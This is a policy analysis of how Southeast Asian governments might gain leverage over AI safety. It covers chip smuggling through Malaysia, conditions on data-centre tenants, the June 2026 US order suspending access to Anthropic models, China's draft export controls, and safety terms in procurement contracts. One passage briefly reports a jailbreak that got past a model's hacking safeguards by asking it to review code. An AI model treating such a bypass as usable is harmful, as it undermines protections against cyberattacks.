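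Malaysian customs officers have since caught some shipments. In June 2026, at Kuala Lumpur's airport, they seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit that the sender had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they stopped another shipment worth 12.2 million US dollars, whose sender had also lied about its contents. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) notes that Malaysia had introduced the permits under American pressure.

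The pressure grew in November, when MITI was investigating whether companies had lawfully re-exported chips that entered Malaysia, according to Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026). A deputy minister said that customs and enforcement agencies would help review shipments (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). Malaysia also asked Washington to clarify its AI chip restrictions and planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once it had an official answer, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The government could send safety conditions to the projects in the same way.

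On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the authorities were struggling to enforce the rules because they lacked proper records of who the customers were. This weakens the argument that chips are easy to trace, because they can be traced only if someone records who buys them, and in this case that was Nvidia or the US government. A government that doesn't know who owns the chips in its country can't ask the owners about their training runs. The obvious first step would be for Malaysia to keep its own register of chip imports.

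Smuggling also accounts for fewer chips than deals with cloud providers. ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a provider called Aolani Cloud, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). The hardware cost more than 2.5 billion dollars, or about 70,000 dollars per chip. At that price, the shipment that customs stopped in October would contain fewer than 200 chips.

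ByteDance could do this lawfully because the chips stay in Malaysia while its engineers use them from elsewhere. The stated purpose is AI research, which probably includes training. On the same assumptions as for Batam, a cluster of this size would pass 10²⁵ operations in about four days and 10²⁶ in about five weeks. So Malaysia may host large training runs by a Chinese developer, but it has set no rules for them, not even a requirement to notify the government. China's domestic rules would apply to ByteDance, and California's might too if it sold the model there.

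Other Chinese companies are building in the region. Tencent and Alibaba have invested in Johor, and RangeIDC is backing a US$5 billion project in Batam, according to Bernama's *Batam Set to Host US$5 Bln AI Data Centre Project* (2026). These projects could help Malaysian or Indonesian officials get information about Chinese models, because the models' developers may be more willing to answer questions from a government whose electricity they need.

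### How easily tenants could leave

Any condition a host government sets raises the worry that tenants will go to a neighbouring country. An analyst at the property company Savills told Reuters in July that investment might start to move as Malaysia tightened its scrutiny, and that he already saw more enquiries about Thailand. Thailand is trying to attract this investment with a "FastPass" that speeds up permits for selected projects. DayOne operates in both Johor and Batam, so a tenant could move from Malaysia to Indonesia and keep the same landlord.

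A large tenant that wanted to leave Johor, however, would have to wait for someone to build space elsewhere. In Knight Frank's figures, 23.3 percent of Bangkok's rentable space was empty, compared with 0.7 percent of Johor's. But Bangkok had only 134 MW running, so its empty space came to roughly 30 MW, less than a tenth of the planned campus in Batam.

Electricity costs also affect whether a tenant would leave Malaysia. *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (Stan, 2026) puts industrial electricity at 6 to 9 US cents per kilowatt-hour in Malaysia and 21 to 24 cents in Singapore. At the middle of each range, a 360 MW site running at full power would pay about $470 million a year more in Singapore. A tenant is very unlikely to accept that to avoid a reporting form. The difference would be much smaller in Thailand, so a tenant might move there instead, but a delay of several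 months would still cost far more than the paperwork.

Host countries therefore seem able to impose mild conditions without deterring investment, but not severe ones. A company would probably accept having to name its customers and report its largest runs. It would be much more reluctant to build where a minister could halt a run partway through, or where officials might leak its plans to a competitor. The host also has more leverage after construction. Beforehand, the investor can choose another country. Once it has spent billions of dollars on the site, it has to accept new rules, but the next investor will be watching how the government behaves.

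Investors do react to uncertainty. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that banking executives said in November that about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centres in Malaysia had stalled. The sector was then facing possible American controls and a smuggling investigation, so the stalled deals are weak evidence of how it would respond to a clear safety rule. Yet only a month earlier, DayOne had doubled its financing for Johor to 30 billion ringgit, according to *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026). Lenders had tolerated years of rules on water and electricity, but became nervous when the supply of chips was in doubt.

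### Singapore's rationing

Singapore shows that a host can set strict terms when many companies want to build there. It stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 and has rationed them since. In August 2026 two government agencies chose four of more than 20 proposals, giving Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia 50 MW each (EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2026)). The companies must get at least half their power from green sources and bring research partnerships or other benefits.

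These obligations cover energy and economic benefit, but not customer checks or training runs. A safety condition would fit well with one of the exercise's stated aims, to strengthen Singapore's standing as a trusted hub for AI. With five applicants for each of the four places, Singapore could have added such a condition and still filled every place. It will consider another round in 18 to 24 months.

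Rationing also shows the limits of acting alone. Johor benefited most from Singapore's pause, gaining about US$35 billion of investment, according to AsiaOne. If Singapore had refused to host certain kinds of training during those years, most of that work would have moved to Johor. Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore could prevent this by agreeing on the same modest conditions. They host most of the region's large sites, so they would not need to wait for all eleven ASEAN members, and "ASEAN Minus X" would allow them to go ahead.

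### Training, inference and American law

Even a common rule would have a limited effect on training. A model trained in Texas can be on sale in Kuala Lumpur the same day, so refusing to host a training run only moves the making of a dangerous model elsewhere. A developer that lost access to Johor would be delayed but would recover, because the region has a small share of the world's chips. When Epoch AI launched its data-centre database, companies had received chips equivalent to about 15 million H100s, and Nusajaya's 584,000 would be about 4 percent of that.

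Inference is different because a model has to run somewhere each time someone uses it. Providers in Johor and Batam could require customers to keep logs or to cut off users who attack others. These requirements would address misuse more directly than a training threshold, but they would miss small customers. A criminal group could run Kimi K3 on a single rented server among thousands, and no provider would report a rental that small. The group could also rent a server in a country without such requirements.

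The last objection is that the United States already controls the chips. American export law covers advanced Nvidia chips even after they leave the country, so Washington can decide who receives them in Malaysia and whether they may be re-exported. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes three levels of control: having data centres on one's territory, having one's own companies own them, and making the chips. Malaysia has the first and a little of the second. Indonesia mostly has the first, since a Singaporean company and an Australian one will build and run the Batam campus with American chips. Neither has the third, and Washington could cut off either country's supply.

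This weakens a host's threat to refuse a tenant, but it gives the host something else to bargain with. The United States needs Malaysian customs officers to open boxes at the airport, and Malaysia has shown that they will. In return, Malaysia has asked for the names of the importers. It could also ask for American agencies' findings from testing frontier models, or for early warning when a model running in its data centres turns out to have a dangerous capability. Singapore and the Philippines have joined Pax Silica, the American technology partnership, and might make the same requests there.

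Malaysia could ask for this now, while Washington still wants its help stopping smuggling. But without its own import register or customer checks, it would have trouble acting on a warning, because it would not know which of its 117 projects to contact.

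## Whether buying foreign models gives leverage

Few Southeast Asian countries host large data centres, but people in all eleven use foreign AI models. A government that buys these models might want the developer to provide continued access and evidence that the models are safe. In 2026 the US and Chinese governments moved to control who abroad can use their countries' best models, which made access look much less secure. Safety evidence is easier to get, because developers already have to document much of it for other governments.

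### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards against hacking. A week earlier, President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show their most capable models to the US government before release.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. He ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to either model, wherever they lived, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Lutnick would allow exceptions only by licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models running.

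Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. He gave no technical details. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

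According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick based the controls on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model as a controlled technology. It also treated remote use as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software from abroad was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. If the department's reading stands, it could order any American developer to cut off a bank in Jakarta that only uses the developer's models remotely.

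The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let listed organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the listed organisations as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, and the company began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day.

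In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and tell it about malicious activity (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. He also wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). But in July, Mythos 5 was still available only to selected American organisations, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*.

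The episode is good evidence of how fast a supplier can disappear, but weak evidence of how much harm that would cause. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few companies in Southeast Asia could have depended on it. An order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would do far more damage.

The order may even have made the region a little safer for a few weeks by keeping a strong hacking tool from foreign attackers. But it also took the tool away from foreign defenders, and Axios reported that this hurt the cyber defences of American allies.

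### Reactions in Southeast Asia

Singaporean member of parliament Kenneth Tiong asked whether the country needed continued access to frontier models, how the government would secure it, and what lag behind the frontier would be acceptable. The digital ministry replied on 7 July that frontier models help with some uses, such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these are a small part of demand and capable models are already available for most of the rest (MDDI (2026)). It said export controls and geopolitics would continue to affect access, so Singapore should be "realistic", make the most of what it could get and use several suppliers. It did not specify an acceptable lag.

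This seems right for most uses. But the ministry gave cybersecurity as an example of a use that needs frontier models, and that is also the ability that worried Washington. The US is therefore most likely to withhold the models that Singapore needs most.

Roy Ka-Wei Lee (2026), an AI researcher at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, was more worried. In *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, he wrote that "access is not the same as control". He wants important services to be able to switch between models. A public-service assistant might use a small local model for routine questions and a frontier model for complex ones, and pass sensitive decisions to a person. If the frontier model became unavailable, the service would slow down but not stop. He also wants the government to record which critical services depend on which foreign models.

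The region's own models can't yet replace foreign ones for difficult work. The newsletter Asia Tech Review notes in *Anthropic puts sovereign AI on Asia's agenda* that SEA-LION is far behind the leading models. Indonesia has Sahabat-AI, from the technology company GoTo, and Malaysia has ILMU, but many governments may not want to pay for the long effort needed to catch up. Ye and Daniels, in an essay for the Asia Society, expect such ambitions to become more expensive if the world market treats smaller countries as buyers rather than partners.

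The consultancy McKinsey estimates that local AI costs 10 to 30 percent more, according to The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable*. The June outage lasted about 19 days, or 5 percent of a year. If an outage that long happened every year, going without a letter-drafting tool for 19 days would be cheaper than paying at least 10 percent more all year. The extra cost might be worth it for a hospital's triage system, though keeping a second foreign model ready would usually be cheaper.

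### China's draft export controls

China, the region's other main supplier, published its own draft export controls on 16 October. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft, from the Chinese ministries of commerce and of science and technology, covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

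The AI bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. China could also restrict exports of models with two trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. The commerce ministry said the measures were meant partly to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The size limit resembles a compute threshold, but the capability clause could also cover smaller models.

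The draft's effect on buyers depends on how they use a model. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. A Thai company that sends questions to Moonshot's servers in China would therefore notice no difference, but Alibaba would probably need a licence to run a restricted model in a Johor data centre for Malaysian customers. Technology that is already public is exempt, so anyone can keep using the copies of K3 on the internet. New open-source exports would go through simpler licensing.

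China's draft would make it harder for Southeast Asian governments to get copies of models to run on local servers, leaving them with remote access. Remote access is less secure because a supplier can end it within hours, while a local copy keeps working. Some transfers have already needed advance registration since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

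The United States has shown that it will cut off remote use of its models, and China wants a say over moving the models themselves. Buying from both protects a country against a sudden decision by one of them. Downloading a good open-weight model now and keeping the copy protects it against both, though the copy will become outdated.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Both powers have also set up groups that Southeast Asian states can join. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, chipmaking equipment, AI technology and rare earth minerals. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members, according to Wong and colleagues. WAICO presents itself as a defender of emerging economies and accessible AI, and China's many open-weight models support that claim.

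Singapore and the Philippines are the only ASEAN members of Pax Silica. Wong and colleagues write that Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which rely heavily on both US and Chinese technology, have stayed out. Protesters marched against Pax Silica in Manila in August.

Pax Silica's stated purpose concerns who can make and buy the hardware, and security in that sense means keeping supplies from a rival. WAICO's stated purpose concerns access and development. Neither grouping is mainly about frontier risk. A government could belong to either and still have no test results for the models it uses.

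Membership in Pax Silica matters more for bargaining than buying models does. In January Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, said he was not interested in a "purity test" for partners that also worked with China. By September Reuters had seen a draft American letter telling members that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It is unclear whether Washington sent it. If the United States made its partners choose between it and China, Singapore and the Philippines would lose some of the bargaining power they get from being able to buy from both.

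The United States and China both still want foreign customers for their AI. The US government runs a programme to sell complete packages of American AI abroad while moving towards a licensing system centred on Washington, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. Chinese open models are popular in many developing countries as a compromise between price and performance, according to Fortune (2026). It quoted Counterpoint Research analyst Neil Shah, who called the June order "a great move for China" because the country has its own chips and software, even though US export controls keep it from the cutting edge.

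China and ASEAN have named 2027 their Year of AI cooperation, according to *China-ASEAN Summit yields progress on FTA, AI co-op* (2026), a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. One of the report's examples is a bilingual early-warning system for disease outbreaks, which health officials in Guangxi share with neighbouring Vietnamese provinces. The system would help in an epidemic whether or not AI had helped cause it. The year would also be a good occasion to ask Chinese developers for safety tests, since Beijing wants the year to succeed and gave human control as a reason for its export rules.

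### What a buyer can ask for

Governments can begin with the AI they buy themselves. Thailand planned to spend 1.6 billion baht (about 50 million US dollars, or about ten dollars a person) on a year of premium AI tools for five million citizens. Critics objected to the scheme's short duration and to how the tender was run. Thailand could include safety terms in such a tender, and one percent of the budget, about 500,000 dollars, would pay for a good deal of testing in Thai.

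A contract could ask the developer for:

- its safety framework and latest results on weapons, hacking and loss of control
- the rate at which the model refuses harmful requests in the national language
- a warning when it catches someone using its models to attack targets in the country
- notice before it withdraws or replaces a model, as far as the law allows

The warning about attacks is very similar to what Anthropic has already promised the US government, so it would only need to send some of the same information to Hanoi or Manila. The notice clause would have been useless in June, when Anthropic had to comply at once.

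ASEAN already encourages disclosure in general terms. The 2025 Guide says that organisations in the region increasingly rely on other companies' models, so developers need to pass on important information while protecting their trade secrets. It suggests that members "look at guidelines around common disclosure elements" but does not list any. It also calls evaluation at the point of deployment "particularly useful" for models bought from others. ASEAN could extend both suggestions to dangerous capabilities in a few sentences.

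Much of the paperwork already exists because of the EU. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to describe their models' abilities and limits to companies that build on them, and to keep a fuller technical file for regulators. Companies that signed the code of practice also send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models, and publish a summary where necessary. California's law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A Vietnamese ministry could ask for everything a European customer gets, and providing it would take the developer almost no extra work.

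This route is limited because the confidential reports go to European officials, and a developer may refuse to share them more widely. The documents also contain little about how a model behaves in Khmer or Burmese, and a Chinese company that sells mainly in Asia may have documented much less.

Testing can fill some of these gaps. Anyone can test an open-weight model without asking its developer, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. Buyers of a closed model can test the version on sale, but they rely on the developer for the results of tests run before release or with the safeguards off. Buyers therefore need disclosure more for American models such as Fable 5, and mostly need testers for Chinese open-weight models.

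Testing also has to continue after a purchase. Developers often update closed models, so a model that refused to help with a nerve agent in March might behave differently in June. A contract could require notice of each major update, and a public university could then rerun the same questions in a few days.

Procurement rules apply only to what governments buy. They don't constrain a scam compound or a private company in Cebu choosing a chatbot. Better-informed buying can protect public services and reward developers that test carefully, but it will do little to stop someone who wants to misuse a model.

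### Market size and the threat to leave

Southeast Asia has more people than the EU, but it is not a single market for developers. Trade within ASEAN is less than a quarter of its members' total trade, compared with about 60 percent in the EU, according to Taipei Times (2025). Each ASEAN country also has its own rules on AI. Singapore has one of the highest rates of AI use in the world, but only about three million users. Anthropic said in June that Fable 5 was serving hundreds of millions of people, so even Thailand's five million subscriptions would be at most a few percent of a leading model's users.

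A developer will accept a condition if meeting it costs less than leaving the market. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes a profit of 10 million dollars a year in Thailand. It would spend 50,000 dollars on sending documents and answering questions. It would not spend 15 million a year on separate Thai safety tests before each release, and would probably keep its newest models out of the country instead. If six ASEAN governments accepted the same tests, and the company made 60 million dollars a year in those six markets, paying for the tests would make sense. But the company would also have to consider whether fifty other countries would then ask for tests of their own, so the most it would spend is probably less than its profit in those markets.

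Leaving a market is also easier for a model developer than for the owner of a data centre. Even the EU cannot always prevent it. In 2024 Meta kept some of its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. A developer could do the same in Malaysia and lose much less.

Competition between American and Chinese suppliers helps a government bargain over price and access, but not necessarily over safety. If an American company refuses to provide test results and a ministry then buys a cheaper Chinese model without any, the ministry has punished the refusal but still has no evidence that the model it bought is safe. The threat to switch improves safety only if the ministry asks both suppliers for the same evidence and is willing to go without a model that lacks it. Singapore's digital ministry has said that capable models are available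 for most uses, so a government can often do without the newest one.

Open-weight models have a similar effect on the bargain because they give a government a fallback that no supplier can switch off, which makes it easier to refuse a closed model. But they also limit what any condition of sale can achieve. If Indonesia banned the sale of untested models, a criminal could still download K3.

### One country or several

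| Instrument | Can one country do it? | What several countries add |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback models and continuity plans | Yes | Shared regional models such as SEA-LION |
| Contracts that ask for existing EU or Californian documents | Yes | Common wording, so that small ministries need not write their own |
| Warnings about attacks on the country | Probably, since they cost the developer little | Warnings that also reach the neighbours |
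| Tests in the national language | Yes, if it has testers | Tests in Lao, Khmer and Burmese |
| Documents written specially for the region | Unlikely | Enough customers to make them worth writing |
| Testing before release | Unlikely, except perhaps for Singapore | A stronger request, which developers might still refuse |
| A legal ban on selling untested models | Risky, because the developer can leave | Less risk, if large markets such as Indonesia and Vietnam take part |

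Most measures that a country can take alone are inexpensive, and no government needs to wait for ASEAN to adopt them. They would also produce evidence that helps with the harder measures. If five ministries put the same questions in their contracts and a developer answered only three of the ministries, the other two would know to press for the same answers.

A voluntary disclosure list is the most realistic joint step, because ASEAN has already said it should explore one and the list would bind nobody. The working group on AI governance could start from the model documentation form in the EU's code of practice, which developers already know how to fill in, and add questions about dangerous capabilities and about model refusals in each of the region's national languages.
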